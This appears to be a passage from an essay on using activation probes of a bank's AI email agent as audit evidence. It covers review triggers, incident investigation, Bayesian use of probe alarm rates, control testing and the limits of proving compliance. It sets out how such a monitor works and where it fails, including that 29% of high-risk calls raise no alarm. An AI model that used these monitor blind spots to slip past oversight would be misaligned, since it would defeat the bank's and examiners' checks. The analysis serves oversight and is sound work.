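**Prompting a review** requires the least from a reading, because a person examines the other evidence before anyone draws a conclusion. The PCAOB allows auditors to select items that look suspicious or risky, but not to project the results onto all the other items. If 3% of flagged emails turn out to be wrong, the auditor can't infer the share of wrong emails overall and needs a separate random sample to estimate it.

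**Investigating an incident** can tolerate errors for a similar reason, since investigators can test a lead before they rely on it. Suppose the agent gave a customer an outdated interest rate. A high tool-need score would suggest that the model's activations had contained a signal for a look-up that never followed, so an engineer might enforce the look-up. A low score would suggest that the signal was missing, so the engineer might rewrite the instructions instead. Neither score would justify inferring that the agent was careless or meant to deceive anyone.

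A probe with many false alarms can still support other evidence. At the published rates, an alarm is more than 30 times as likely for a high-risk call as for another call (71% versus 2.2%). If other evidence had already put the probability that a call was high-risk at 50%, an alarm would raise it to about 97%. This holds only if the two pieces of evidence are independent and the error rates apply to the bank's agent. A model that classifies the email's text and a probe that reacts to the same words aren't independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

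The bank also can't keep only the readings that help it. The PCAOB also counts information that contradicts the company's claims as audit evidence. When sources conflict, the auditor has to do the work needed to resolve the conflict, so a high risk score on an email that the bank calls routine deserves an explanation.

Internal readings are most useful for **testing a control** when the monitor is itself the control. If the bank tells examiners that a probe checks every outgoing email, stored scores are direct evidence that it ran, and the gateway's log can show that each alarm led to a hold. Software can check both for every email, without sampling. Testing whether the probe catches bad emails requires planted cases. For other controls, such as the block on account numbers, dummy emails are a far better test than activations.

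Today's internal readings can't prove compliance. At the published rates, 29% of high-risk calls raise no alarm, so the absence of an alarm can't show that an email was harmless. The main problem is that readings of the model can't show whether a colleague gave a required approval, and better accuracy wouldn't change that. The exception is a rule about the score itself, such as "no email may leave with a risk score above 0.8". The action record would then have to include the score, which together with the gateway's log could show that the bank followed its rule.
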